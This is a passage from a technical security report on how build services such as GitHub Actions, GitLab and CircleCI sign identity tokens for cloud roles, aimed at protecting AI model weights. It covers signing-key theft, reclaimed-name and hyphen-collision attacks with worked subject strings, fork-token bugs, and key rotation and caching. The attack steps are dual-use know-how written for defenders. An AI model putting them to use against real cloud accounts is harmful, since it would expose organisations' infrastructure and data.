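Microsoft has not established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer. In a September 2023 post, it wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It never found a dump that contained the key, and it didn't correct the post until March 2024. The Board considered a theft far more serious when the route is unknown, because the company can't be sure it has shut the intruders out. It was also unclear whether the group had taken other keys.

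### Where build issuers differ

The comparison holds for the basic mechanism. One key signed tokens for a very large number of customers, the receiving service judged the tokens by their signature, and Microsoft found no sign of a break-in to its identity system. The Board recommends that providers use a separate key for each customer, which would also limit the reach of a key theft from a build issuer.

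In other respects, a build issuer's customers would be worse off. Storm-0558 needed the validation flaw to get from consumer accounts to business ones. A thief with GitHub Actions' signing key wouldn't need a software flaw, because customers' cloud accounts are supposed to accept tokens signed with it.

Microsoft also ran both the issuer and the email service, so it could search the email logs for forged tokens, identify most of the victims and clear its own caches so that the tokens stopped working. GitHub can't search the logs of AWS, Google Cloud, PyPI or a customer's Vault server. It could replace its key, but each relying party or customer would have to search its own logs to find out whether the thief had used forged tokens there.

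Microsoft's stolen key was old, and its identity system no longer signed anything with it. Every token that bore the key's signature was therefore a forgery, so investigators could list the attacker's actions by searching for the key. The same search would not isolate forgeries made with a build issuer's current key, because that key also signs every genuine job's token. Investigators would have to match each token exchange in the cloud logs to a real job in the build service's records.

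A few differences favour the build issuer's customers. Role names are harder to find than email addresses. A customer can put a network condition on its most important roles. And if an issuer replaces its keys regularly, a stolen key won't stay useful for seven years.

### How likely a theft is

No theft of a CI provider's token-signing key is publicly known, but the record is too short to show that such thefts are rare. GitHub, GitLab.com and CircleCI have each been signing build tokens for roughly five years, or about 15 issuer-years in total. If thefts happened at a rate of *r* per issuer-year, the chance of seeing none would be *e*^(−15*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is 0.2. The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one theft every five issuer-years. If half of all thefts never became public, that limit would double. The Microsoft case suggests that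 it is reasonable to allow for hidden thefts.

The evidence from near misses is more informative, and most of it concerns GitHub. On 26 December 2023 a researcher at the security firm STAR Labs reported a flaw that exposed credentials inside one of GitHub's production containers, the isolated environments in which its software runs. STAR Labs' *Send()-ing Myself Belated Christmas Gifts* (2024) describes a one-line vulnerability that the finder at first thought was minor, but that revealed all the container's environment variables, including many access keys and secrets. GitHub (2024) reports that it fixed the flaw the same day and replaced every credential that might have been exposed, which disrupted its services for three days. It concluded with high confidence, based on its logs and the unusual nature of the flaw, that nobody had exploited it earlier.

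GitHub did not name the Actions token-signing key among the credentials it replaced, but we can infer little from this about whether it replaced that key. The post listed the keys whose replacement might require customers to act, and said that most of the replacements had no effect on customers. Relying parties download GitHub's token-signing keys automatically, so the post would not normally have listed a new one.

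The list did include the private key GitHub uses to sign code changes made through its website. If GitHub replaced that key because the container exposed it, as the post implies, a one-line bug was enough to put one of GitHub's signing keys within reach of an outsider. That doesn't mean GitHub stored the token-signing key the same way. Heilman left open whether GitHub keeps that key in an HSM, which would make it much harder to steal. An intruder who controlled the software that sends requests to the HSM could still have the HSM sign false tokens, but only until GitHub removed the intruder.

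The more serious incident came in May 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) reports that an intruder got into GitHub's internal systems from an employee's device, through a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) describes the attacker's claim to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories as consistent with the company's findings at that point. GitHub had no evidence of access to customers' own repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reports that a group was allegedly offering the stolen repositories for $95,000.

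GitHub replaced its most critical secrets within about a day. It later replaced the key that signs software updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version customers run on their own machines. That key is unrelated to build tokens, and GitHub did not mention the Actions token-signing key. It promised a fuller report at the end of the investigation.

Even if the stolen repositories contained no signing key, the theft may make it easier to steal one later. Schneier argued in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* (2023) that capable attackers steal infrastructure companies' source code to search it for weaknesses, which they then use against the companies' customers. Storm-0558 seems to have prepared in a similar way. In 2021 it searched Microsoft's corporate network for documents about identity systems, although Microsoft has no direct evidence that this led to the key.

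The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) traces the attack on GitHub to the compromise of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. The same compromise also affected the AI developers OpenAI and Mistral AI. CircleCI (2023) urged customers to replace their stored secrets after a breach that year. These incidents show that attackers do get inside build services, but none of them shows that anyone has reached a token-signing key.

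This record doesn't support a defensible annual probability of theft, but assumed rates can still test whether the conclusion depends on that number. If each issuer has a 1% chance of theft a year, a company that trusts one issuer has about a 10% chance of facing a theft within ten years, and a company that trusts three has about a 26% chance, assuming the thefts are independent. At 0.1% a year, the figures are about 1% and 3%. At either rate, the hypothetical developer would have at least five roles exposing its weights. It can remove that exposure itself, whereas protecting the key is up to GitHub.

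## Estimating what a claim-generation bug would open

A claim-generation bug is a mistake in how the issuer's software assembles a token's claims just before signing. The software draws these claims from its own database, names that customers chose, and its record of what started the job. The signature is still valid, so AWS can't detect the error.

Researchers have found three kinds of mistake. Some issuers identify a project by a name that can later pass to another owner. Some join several values in a way that gives two different jobs the same string. Some have given a project's identity to jobs that run an outsider's code.

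Let *T* be the set of tokens an outsider can obtain through a particular bug or key theft. A role is open to the outsider if at least one token in *T* meets every condition in the role's trust policy. After a key theft, *T* contains every possible token, so conditions on claims make no difference. With a bug, the issuer usually gets only one or two claims wrong, so a condition on one of the correct claims can keep the outsider out.

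### Names that a stranger can take over

In *Sub:jugation*, Skverer (2026) measured how often cloud accounts trust GitHub names that nobody holds any more. Skverer works for Astrix, a security company that monitors customers' cloud accounts and sells a product for finding forgotten identities in them.

In Skverer's example, a finance team shuts down a project and deletes the repository `corp-payments/payment-service` and its GitHub account, but forgets to remove the AWS role that trusts the repository. Whoever registers `corp-payments` next can recreate the repository and use the role.

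To find out how common this is, Skverer took every AWS and Azure identity in the customers' accounts that trusted GitHub's issuer, read the owner's name from its subject condition, and checked whether anyone on GitHub still held that name. In AWS, 14% of the names were free to claim, and in Azure, 24% were. On average, more than 12 cloud identities trusted a repository under each abandoned name, though the abstract of the conference talk, fwd:cloudsec's *Sub:jugation* (2026), gives the average as 10 to 12. About 8% of identities trusted an abandoned name, with no clear difference between old and new ones.

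The 8% figure is more useful to someone estimating their own exposure because it counts identities rather than names. However, it comes from one company's customers, and Skverer doesn't give the number of names checked. A free name also doesn't guarantee a takeover. According to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, GitHub permanently retires the old owner and repository name of a public repository that was heavily used just before the change, such as one with more than 100 clones in the previous week. This protects popular open-source projects, but not a private repository that deploys models.

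Skverer then tested how much an outsider could find without access to anyone's cloud account. Over six months, Skverer searched GitHub's public code and found about 28,000 workflows that request tokens. Skverer confirmed that about 10,000 of them use the tokens to log in to a major cloud, and counted how many had the cloud identity in plain text.

| Cloud | Workflows | With the identity in plain text | Share |
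|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 3,710 | 814 | 22% |
| Azure | 4,794 | 45 | 1% |
| Google Cloud | 1,789 | 514 | 29% |

Azure had the most abandoned names, but its identities are the hardest to find this way, because nearly all Azure workflows keep them in variables.

About 300 new workflows of this kind appear each day. About 60 of the account names in Skverer's collection disappeared from GitHub each month. Multiplying 60 by the 13% of workflows with a visible identity gives the article's estimate that 8 cloud identities a month become available to anyone who looks. This estimate is a product of two averages, not a count of roles that anyone took over. It would be too high if many teams delete the role along with the repository, and too low if a typical abandoned account has several roles.

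### How GitHub, GitLab and HashiCorp responded

Skverer reported the problem to GitHub on 16 February 2025. GitHub confirmed it within three weeks but, by Skverer's account, didn't roll out a lasting fix until 28 May 2026.

GitLab received its report on 31 March 2026. HackerOne, a company that screens bug reports for GitLab, closed it six days later as purely theoretical. GitLab reopened it on 18 May and released a first fix on 1 June.

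GitLab now refuses to issue a token if the subject would contain a project path that a different project used before. The new project must first switch to a subject that begins with its permanent ID, such as `project_id:57382910:ref_type:branch:ref:main`. GitLab's description doesn't limit the refusal to recent changes of ownership, so it should also cover paths that strangers took over before the fix, as long as GitLab has a record of the earlier project.

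GitLab issues tokens to the new project again after it switches to the ID format, but each token still carries the reused path in a separate claim, `project_path`. A Vault role that checks only `project_path` would still accept these tokens.

The third company, HashiCorp, runs HCP Terraform, a hosted service that makes cloud changes from Terraform code. Roles that trust it often have wide powers because they are used to create and delete infrastructure. HashiCorp's *Workload identity* shows a subject made up of the names of the organisation, project and workspace, all of which customers can change. Skverer reported this on 10 May 2026, and on 1 June HashiCorp added a warning for customers who rename an organisation. HashiCorp also promised a permanent change to the subject, but its *Changelog* had no entry for one by 12 November. An AI developer that uses HCP Terraform should therefore never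 give up an organisation name that its cloud roles still trust.

### GitHub's hyphen collision

GitHub's first attempted fix, a hyphenated subject claim announced on 23 April 2026, briefly made the problem worse. New repositories would switch to it on 18 June, and owners of existing ones could switch immediately.

An attacker could register an account name that already looked like someone else's name and ID. Boost Security Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes a test of this with an organisation, `boguscorp` (ID 124409894), and its repository, `whatever` (ID 1219544299). The researcher created a second organisation, `boguscorp-124409894`, with a repository named `whatever-1219544299`, and left it on the old format. The researcher then switched the `boguscorp` repository to the new format.

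```text
boguscorp / whatever, new format:
repo:boguscorp-124409894/whatever-1219544299:ref:refs/heads/main

boguscorp-124409894 / whatever-1219544299, old format:
repo:boguscorp-124409894/whatever-1219544299:ref:refs/heads/main
```

The two strings are identical, so a trust policy that tests only the subject can't tell the real project from the impostor.

The collision arose because GitHub issued both formats at once and a relying party had no way to distinguish them. Each format was unambiguous on its own, because the digits after the last hyphen were always the ID in the new one and the whole string was the name in the old one.

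| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April, about 18:00 | GitHub publishes the announcement |
| 21:54 | Someone registers `aws-2232217`, apparently aimed at AWS's own GitHub organisation |
| 22:18 | The Boost researcher registers a colliding name and gets no warning |
| About 23:00 | GitHub removes the announcement but leaves the feature on |
| 24 April, 14:02 | The researcher reports the flaw through HackerOne |
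| About 15:00 | GitHub turns the feature off |

The feature was available for about 21 hours, and Boost Security Labs knows of no resulting break-ins. GitHub later republished the announcement with `@` instead of the hyphen, which rules out such collisions, and moved the date for new repositories to 15 July.

During those hours, an attacker could prepare an impostor of any active organisation, including ones that would never give up their names. The attack would work once the victim switched to the new format and copied the new subject into its trust policy, as GitHub's settings page advised. An attacker could look up an organisation's ID through GitHub's public interface. A private repository's ID would be harder to get, but many policies use a pattern such as `repo:boguscorp-124409894/*` to trust every repository of an owner, and any repository in the impostor organisation would match that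 pattern.

Turning the feature off didn't repair policies that customers had already changed. The impostor's token is an ordinary old-format token, which GitHub still issues for repositories created before 15 July. Anyone who copied a hyphenated subject into a trust policy in April should remove it, even if their own jobs no longer use it. Searching the subject conditions for the organisation's name followed by a hyphen and its ID will find these policies.

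### What the new format protects

The `@` format protects many customers who don't know about it. Suppose a company gave up the name `octo-org` in 2024 and left behind a role that trusts `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`. If a stranger takes the name today and creates `octo-repo`, the token's subject begins with `repo:octo-org@` followed by the stranger's own ID, so the old policy rejects it even though the company has changed nothing.

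A wildcard can undo this protection. The pattern `repo:octo-org/*` is safe because the new subject has an `@` where the pattern has a slash, but `repo:octo-org*` matches both formats.

Policies that test other claims don't benefit, because the `repository` and `repository_owner` claims still contain only names. This matters most on Google Cloud and Vault, where administrators often test these claims directly. GitHub's *Security Considerations*, a guide to connecting GitHub jobs to Google Cloud, warns that someone could take a deleted organisation's name, and recommends testing the numeric claims, whose values GitHub never reuses.

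Skverer advises that abandoned GitHub names need no further work once GitHub's change is in place. That is too optimistic. GitHub applies the new format to repositories created after 15 July 2026, so a stranger who reclaimed a name and created the repository before then still gets the names-only subject, and old policies still accept it. GitHub has not announced any search for such repositories. A customer can check each owner's name that appears in its trust policies:

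```bash
gh api users/OWNER --jq .id
```

If the command prints the customer's own ID, the name is still safe. If it prints a different ID, someone else has the name, and the customer should immediately delete any role that trusts the name or add a numeric condition. If the command returns an account-not-found error, the name is free.

Even a free name may carry risk. GitHub moves a repository to the new format when someone renames or transfers it, but the documentation doesn't cover what happens when someone renames an organisation. If the organisation's repositories keep the old format, an attacker could rename an existing organisation to the abandoned name and obtain the old subjects. One of its old repositories would already need to have the right name, unless the policy trusted all of the owner's repositories. Anyone with a spare organisation that has a repository from before July can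 test this by renaming the organisation and checking the subject in GitHub's preview.

The owner of an existing repository can opt in to the new format, but has to update the relying parties too. On Azure, Microsoft recommends adding a second credential with the new subject, testing it, and then deleting the old one, according to *Microsoft Entra* on Entra Diff, a site that tracks Microsoft's notices and documentation. The last step is easy to forget because everything already works, but the Azure identity still trusts the old subject until someone deletes the old credential.

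### Jobs that run an outsider's code

Open-source projects accept changes from people they don't know. A contributor copies the repository (the copy is called a fork), edits the copy, and opens a pull request. The build service then usually tests the contributor's code in a job that belongs to the original project, and the issuer has to determine whose identity that job should get.

CircleCI originally gave forked builds the identity of the original project. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could fork a public repository that used CircleCI, open a pull request, and receive a token with that identity. Every claim about the project was accurate, since the job did run there, but the token was misleading because a stranger had written the job's instructions. On 13 June 2023 CircleCI introduced a default that withholds tokens from forked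 builds, and it said its customers had identified no vulnerabilities. A project can still turn the tokens back on through the setting "Pass Secrets to Forked Builds", so the inventory should record that setting for each public CircleCI project.

GitLab had a similar bug two years later. In *CI ID Token Manipulated claims vulnerability for forked projects MR pipelines*, skybound (2025) reported that a developer without permission to change a project's protected `main` branch could obtain a token with that branch's subject. To do this, the developer had to fork the project and open a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) from the fork's own `main` branch.

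| Claim | Genuine run on `main` | Run started from the fork |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | `project_path:…/oidc:ref_type:branch:ref:main` | The same |
| `ref_protected` | `true` | `false` |
| `pipeline_source` | `push` | `merge_request_event` |
| `user_access_level` | `owner` | `developer` |

A condition requiring `ref_protected` to be `true` would have stopped this, and AWS can now test that claim for GitLab.com. A condition on the numeric project ID would not have stopped it. GitLab's *Add job project related claims in CI ID Tokens* explains that the project claims always named the project in which the job ran, which was the victim's.

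GitLab fixed the bug by changing what the existing claims meant. In a merge request from a fork, `project_id` now identifies the fork. Relying parties could then no longer tell where the job had run, so GitLab added claims beginning with `job_project_` to identify that project. Someone who wrote a policy before the change may now be testing something different from what they intended. A policy that tests only `job_project_id` would again accept a fork's merge request.

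Outsiders can also choose the values of some claims. Any GitHub user can name a workflow `deploy` or a branch `release`, so workflow and branch claims are useful only alongside one that identifies the repository. Unit 42 showed that the order of the claims also matters if a customer designs its own subject. Suppose the subject is `workflow:my_workflow:repo:org_name/repo_name`. An attacker could name a workflow `my_workflow:repo:org_name/repo_name`, include only the workflow claim in their own subject, and get the same string. According to GitHub's reference, a colon inside a value becomes `%3A` in the subject, which prevents this attack, but putting the repository first is still a sensible precaution.

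### Where numeric IDs help

Requiring a specific numeric repository ID blocks someone who has only taken over the repository's name, since they can't obtain the original number, but not someone who has stolen the issuer's signing key and can sign a token with any ID.

The next table compares conditions on a role. "Fork" means a bug like CircleCI's or GitLab's, in which an outsider's code gets the project's identity.

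| Condition | Reclaimed name | Hyphen collision | Fork | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact subject made of names only | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Exact subject in the hyphenated format | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Numeric repository ID in its own claim | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Protected branch, where the issuer states this | Fails | Fails | Works in GitLab's case | Fails |
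| Company network | Works | Works | Fails if the outsider's job runs inside the network | Works unless the thief has a foothold inside |

For `example-lab`, whose repository has the ID 74, the condition could look like this:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-lab/weights-release:environment:prod",
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:repository_id": "74",
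  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
}
```

This keeps the old subject, so an existing repository's jobs keep working without a change of format. The ID is in a separate claim, so nobody can imitate it by choosing an account name. The same two features would have protected a customer during the hyphen episode.

According to Boost Security Labs, PyPI already checks the numeric owner ID and ignores the subject, so the hyphen collision couldn't affect it. On npm, RubyGems and crates.io, package owners type in names. These registries may convert the names to IDs internally, but this isn't clear from their public documentation.

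Microsoft now requires numeric IDs in some cases. Azure's standard credentials can match only the subject, but a newer kind, still in preview, can test several claims. Entra Diff's *Workload Identities Github Immutable Subjects* (2026) shows that, for GitHub, the newer kind must test the repository ID, the owner ID or both, in addition to the subject. A repository keeps its ID when it moves to a new owner, so testing both IDs prevents a repository that the company has sold or given away from continuing to use the credential.

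On AWS, a company can also apply such a rule to many roles at once, because administrators can use the GitHub claims in resource control policies, which set limits across all the accounts in an AWS organisation. One policy could reject every GitHub token that lacks the company's enterprise ID. That would stop strangers with reclaimed names or colliding strings from using those roles, including forgotten ones.

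### The same 120 roles

A stolen GitHub key could directly open 117 of the hypothetical developer's 120 AWS roles, including 5 that read model weights. Suppose that in April 2026 the developer adopted the hyphenated subject on 10 of those 117, including 2 that read weights. The hyphen collision would open only those 10, because the other 107 still require the old format without IDs, which an impostor's token can't match. If the developer had also required the repository's ID as a separate claim on the 10 roles, the collision would open none.

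Other bugs would open different sets of roles. None of the affected roles in the estimates below has a network condition. The figure of 12 roles for an abandoned name is close to Skverer's average. The last row is for a hypothetical case in which GitHub makes the same mistake as CircleCI.

| Fault | Roles affected by it | Open now | Open with repository IDs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyphen collision | 10 that use the hyphenated subject | 10 | 0 |
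| Name reclaimed before 15 July 2026 | 12 that trust an abandoned organisation | 12 | 0 |
| Tokens given to forks | 6 that trust public repositories | 6 | 6 |
| Stolen signing key | 117 that trust GitHub's issuer and have no network condition | 117 | 117 |

As with a stolen key, these are direct counts, and following each role's links may raise them.

The 117 is also the upper limit for a claim-generation bug. A bug that let any job choose its own repository ID and the matching names would be as damaging as a stolen key for as long as it lasted. Nobody has reported such a bug at GitHub, GitLab or CircleCI. The issuer could end it by fixing its software, and could search its records for the jobs that had received false tokens, whereas tokens forged with a stolen key leave no such records with the issuer.

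Smaller bugs are common enough to plan for. Researchers have published at least five at these three companies: reused names and the hyphen collision at GitHub, reused names and the merge request bug at GitLab, and the forked builds at CircleCI. The three companies have signed build tokens for a combined total of roughly 15 years, so this is about one bug per issuer every three years. There are no known key thefts over the same period. At that rate, which counts discoveries rather than attacks, a company that trusts all three issuers should expect to hear of about one new bug a year. Numeric conditions would have blocked three of the five published bugs.

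### Questions for judging an issuer's claims

These questions apply to any issuer, including one a company builds for itself. A customer can answer most of them with two test accounts and a job that prints its token's claims.

1. Can a subject pass to a different owner? Delete a test project, create another with the same name from the second account, and compare the subjects. If they match, every role that trusts a deleted project is at risk.

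2. Can two different jobs get the same string? The separators should be characters that names can't contain, or the issuer should escape them. The string also needs enough detail. Spacelift (2026), which runs infrastructure changes for its customers, used to give identical subjects to `/root/production/us-east-1` and `/root/staging/us-east-1`, so a cloud provider couldn't tell a staging job from a production one.

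3. Which values can the job's author choose? On GitHub these include the audience and the names of the workflow, branch and environment. A policy needs at least one condition on a value that strangers can't choose.

4. What identity does a job get when it runs code from a fork? Open a pull request from the second account and read the token, if there is one. Repeat the test after changing any setting that passes secrets to forked builds.

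5. Does the token contain permanent IDs as separate claims, and can the relying party test them? HCP Terraform's tokens include an organisation ID, but HCP Terraform wasn't among the issuers in AWS's February announcement, so the ID may be of no use to an AWS customer.

6. What happens to existing policies when the issuer changes a claim? Ask whether it will issue old and new formats at the same time, whether it has checked that they can't collide, and how much notice customers will get if a claim's meaning changes.

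7. How quickly has the issuer fixed earlier reports? For reused names, GitLab took two months to release a first fix and GitHub took 15 to release a lasting one. Customers who had already added numeric conditions didn't have to wait.

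## Checking how an issuer rotates its signing keys

A stolen signing key keeps working until the issuer withdraws it and relying parties stop accepting it. Rotation, the scheduled replacement of signing keys, limits how long an attacker can use a key whose theft goes unnoticed. Customers can't set a shared issuer's rotation schedule, but they can check it from outside because the issuer has to publish its public keys.

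### A planned rotation, step by step

Relying parties usually cache the JWKS instead of downloading it for every token, and the issuer can't tell when each of them will refresh its copy. During a planned rotation, the issuer therefore publishes the old and new keys together for a time. Let *C* be the longest time a relying party keeps its copy, and *L* the longest lifetime of a token.

1. The issuer creates a new key pair and adds the new public key to its JWKS. It goes on signing with the old key.
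2. It waits for *C*, by which time every copy without the new key has expired.
3. It starts signing with the new key. Once the switch has worked, it can destroy the old private key.
4. It waits for *L*, by which time the last token signed with the old key has expired.
5. It removes the old public key from the JWKS.

The issuer can therefore remove the old key at *C* + *L*. The next table shows an example with a cache time of 24 hours and a token lifetime of 5 minutes.

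| Time since the start | What happens | Keys in the JWKS | Key that signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The issuer publishes the new key | Old and new | Old |
| 24 h | The issuer switches to the new key | Old and new | New |
| 24 h 5 min | The issuer withdraws the old key | New | New |
| 48 h 5 min | The last cached copy of the old key expires | New | New |

If the issuer skips the first wait, relying parties with an outdated copy may reject genuine tokens because they don't recognise the new key. If it skips the second, they may reject a token that a job got just before the switch. CircleCI's tokens last an hour, so with the same cache time its old key would have to stay published for 25 hours. A careful issuer adds a small margin because relying parties allow for clock differences. Anthropic's *WIF reference*, which explains how the company's API accepts tokens from outside issuers, allows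 30 seconds.

The OIDC standard lets an issuer sign with a new key immediately, because a relying party that meets an unfamiliar `kid` is supposed to download the JWKS again. In *Key rotation should require a delay*, a 2020 discussion among the standard's maintainers, one participant pointed out that a relying party may refuse to repeat a download it made in the last 60 seconds, so that nobody can overload it with made-up key identifiers. Another participant thought a mandatory delay was too big a change for a correction to a standard that had been final for years, and the group left the requirement as it was. An issuer that follows the standard can therefore still cause brief failures when it rotates keys.

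GitLab uses a planned rotation for the keys behind its AI features, which are separate from the keys for build jobs. Under the procedure in GitLab's 2024 design record, *Cloud Connector ADR 002*, engineers publish both the old and new keys and allow 96 hours in total, up to 24 for caches to expire and 72 for the tokens' lifetime. GitLab's *Corrective actions for Some users of AI may get 401 unauthorized* describes a rotation in which the service that checks these tokens still had an outdated key set when the new key came into use, and some users got "401 unauthorized" errors.

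### How long relying parties keep a withdrawn key

Relying parties can learn about a new key faster than they drop an old one. Many of them download the JWKS again when they see an unfamiliar `kid`. A withdrawn key stays in the cached copy, so a token forged with that key triggers no download and passes the signature check until the copy expires.

OpenAI documents key caching most clearly. Its service for exchanging outside tokens caches key sets for 600 seconds and refreshes them early if a token has an unknown `kid`. Anthropic gives figures only for new keys. Exchanges can fail for up to a minute if an issuer uses a new key as soon as it is published, and Anthropic advises publishing the key at least 15 minutes before using it. That advice suggests, but does not confirm, that a withdrawn key could stay cached for up to 15 minutes.

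Microsoft advises developers who check its login tokens to keep each signing key for 24 hours and refresh the list every hour, so that their systems respond quickly when a key is withdrawn. In Microsoft's sample algorithm, however, each refresh extends the life of the keys it finds but doesn't delete missing ones, so a withdrawn key can stay in use for up to 24 hours after the last refresh that included it. A review of a relying party's code should therefore check whether it deletes missing keys, because frequent refreshes alone may not remove them promptly.

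A failed key download can make the delay even longer. The service that checks GitLab's AI tokens normally caches keys for 24 hours, but if it can't reach an issuer, it stores the old set for another full period, according to GitLab's *JWKS keys fetch for token-based Authentication*. This keeps the service running through an outage, but an attacker who can block the download can make the service keep accepting a stolen key.

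The three big clouds matter most here, but their cache times are harder to establish. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* says that Google downloads the issuer's keys but gives no cache time there. SecureAuth's *Troubleshooting* reports that Microsoft Entra keeps an outside login provider's old key set until its cache expires, but the report concerns staff logins and doesn't say how long that takes.

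Indirect evidence suggests that AWS caches an issuer's keys for less than a day. In 2022 a GitLab.com customer found that when several jobs asked AWS for credentials at once, all but one failed because AWS couldn't retrieve GitLab's key. AWS lists too many requests to the issuer's address as one possible cause of this error. If AWS had kept a copy of the key for a day, it wouldn't have needed to fetch it for each job. GitLab's *Parallel jobs attempting to AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity in AWS IAM fail with `InvalidIdentityToken` error* proposed adding a header that would let relying parties cache the keys for 18,905 seconds (about five and a quarter hours), which would help only if AWS follows such headers.

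| Relying party | Evidence | *C* to assume for a withdrawn key |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Documented cache time of 600 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Anthropic | Advice to publish new keys 15 minutes ahead | 15 minutes (assumption) |
| Software that follows Microsoft's algorithm | Documented key lifetime of 24 hours | 24 hours |
| AWS | Signs of frequent downloads in 2022 | 24 hours (cautious assumption) |
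| Google Cloud | Downloads keys from the issuer | 24 hours (assumption) |
| Microsoft Entra | Caches key sets for staff logins | 24 hours (assumption) |

The actual delay may be shorter for a busy issuer. Suppose GitHub withdraws a stolen key and starts signing with a new one. The next genuine job's token will carry an unfamiliar `kid`, and a relying party that responds by replacing its whole cached key set will drop the stolen key. Software that follows Microsoft's algorithm wouldn't drop it this way, because it stores keys one by one.

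An organisation can replace these assumptions with measurements, using a test issuer made of two public files.

1. Put a discovery document and a JWKS with two test keys on an HTTPS server. A storage bucket will do; OKD, an open-source version of Kubernetes, keeps its clusters' key sets in one.
2. Register the address with the relying party, and let it grant a role that has no permissions.
3. Exchange a token signed with the first key, so that the relying party caches the set.
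4. Remove the first key from the file, and leave the second.
5. Every minute, sign a new token with the removed key and try to exchange it. The time of the last success gives *C*.

The relying party may run many servers with separate copies of the keys, so an early rejection doesn't end the test. The test is worth repeating with different `Cache-Control` headers, which set how long a client may keep a file. Okta, which sells login services, shortens this time as a key change approaches, so that clients that follow the header refresh in time.

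### Replacing a key in an emergency

If a signing key is stolen, the overlap that protects genuine jobs also lets the thief keep using the key. If the issuer in the example above followed the planned steps, the stolen key could work for another 48 hours and 5 minutes. In an emergency, the issuer should immediately withdraw the old key and start signing with the new one, which cuts the time to *C*, or 24 hours.

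This can make genuine jobs fail. Relying parties that have already refreshed their copy of the keys reject tokens the issuer signed just before the change, while those that haven't reject new tokens unless the unfamiliar `kid` prompts a download. Even then, new tokens may fail for a short time, since Microsoft's algorithm waits at least five minutes between refreshes. At a shared issuer, these failures could interrupt releases at thousands of organisations, so its staff will be under pressure to choose the slower method unless they have decided in advance which to use.

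Withdrawing the key also doesn't cancel cloud credentials the thief has already obtained. If *S* is the longest session the role allows, credentials obtained just before the last cached copy expires can remain valid for *C* + *S* after the withdrawal. With the assumed 24-hour cache time for AWS and a role that allows 12-hour sessions, that is 36 hours. Limiting sessions to one hour reduces it to 25 hours. For Anthropic's API, session length matters more than cache time, because an administrator can let access tokens last up to 24 hours.

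The relying party checks a token's signature when it receives the token, so once it drops the key, it rejects even tokens that the thief forged earlier with distant expiry dates.

Some relying parties let customers shorten *C*. Confluent, a data-streaming company, has an API call that makes its cloud service refresh an issuer's JWKS. For Entra's staff logins, SecureAuth recommends moving to a new discovery address, because Entra has no old copy of the JWKS for that address. One company can manage this for its own login server, but with a shared issuer every customer would have to change its settings.

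### What regular rotation buys

If an issuer replaces its key every *R* days and a thief copies the current key once, at a random moment, the key has *R*/2 days left on average. That is 15 days with monthly rotation and 45 days with a 90-day period. In the earlier example, the cache and token times add about a day.

Rotation protects more against old copies of a key, which a thief may find in a backup or on a discarded disk. If the copy was made at a random moment and is *a* days old, the chance that it still works is 1 − *a*/*R*, or zero once *a* exceeds *R*.

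| Rotation period | Average life left after a theft | Chance that a 20-day-old copy still works |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 78% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 95% |

Rotating signing keys every seven days is practical at large scale. AWS does so for the issuers of its hosted Kubernetes clusters and tells relying parties to follow the cache header, according to *Fetch signing keys to validate OIDC tokens* (2026).

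These averages assume that the thief copies the key once and leaves. Unless an HSM holds the keys, an intruder who keeps access to the issuer can copy each new key, so rotation does not help until the issuer finds and removes the intruder.

Rotation also does little to protect model weights from a thief who is ready to act. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes about two and a quarter hours to copy, so rotating keys every 30 days, or even every 7, is too infrequent to interfere. Rotation is more useful against slower threats, such as a key that someone sells months later or a thief who returns for each new model. An AI developer needs its own controls to stop a quick theft.

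### NIST's draft limits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a maximum recommended period for a signing key that depends on who shares the key (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, NIST IR 8587).

| Who uses the key | Longest recommended period |
|---|---|
| Many customers of a cloud provider | 30 days |
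| One customer of a cloud provider | 3 months |
| One organisation, on its own premises | 1 year |

A build issuer that signs for all its customers with one key resembles the first case, while one that gave each enterprise its own key would fall under the second. The draft also requires providers to limit each key to the smallest reasonable group of customers, much as the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended.

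Its rules for storing keys depend on the US government's rating of how much harm a breach of the system would cause.

| Rating | Where the signing key must be |
|---|---|
| High | An HSM |
| Moderate | An HSM, another secure chip such as a server's Trusted Platform Module, or memory that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine |
| Low | Any of these, or separate software storage |

The alternatives to an HSM are cheaper or faster in some cases, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that they have weaker isolation or can be attacked in more ways. After withdrawing a key pair, the operator must destroy every copy of the private key, including backups. The draft recommends rotating keys automatically, with a period of overlap between old and new keys, and limiting token lifetimes to one hour. All three CI providers can meet that limit, though a GitLab token exceeds it if the job's timeout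 is longer than an hour.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft is for US federal agencies and the cloud providers that serve them, and following it is voluntary unless a contract or government policy requires it. In May 2026 NIST still listed it as an initial public draft, although comments had closed on 30 January. NIST had asked for comments on the length of the key periods, so the final figures may differ. Until the final version is published, a customer can use 30 days as a reasonable benchmark when asking a shared issuer about its key rotation, but can't treat a longer period as a breach of any rule.

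### Three rotation failures

Rotation can break working systems, which gives operators a reason to do it rarely or stop altogether.

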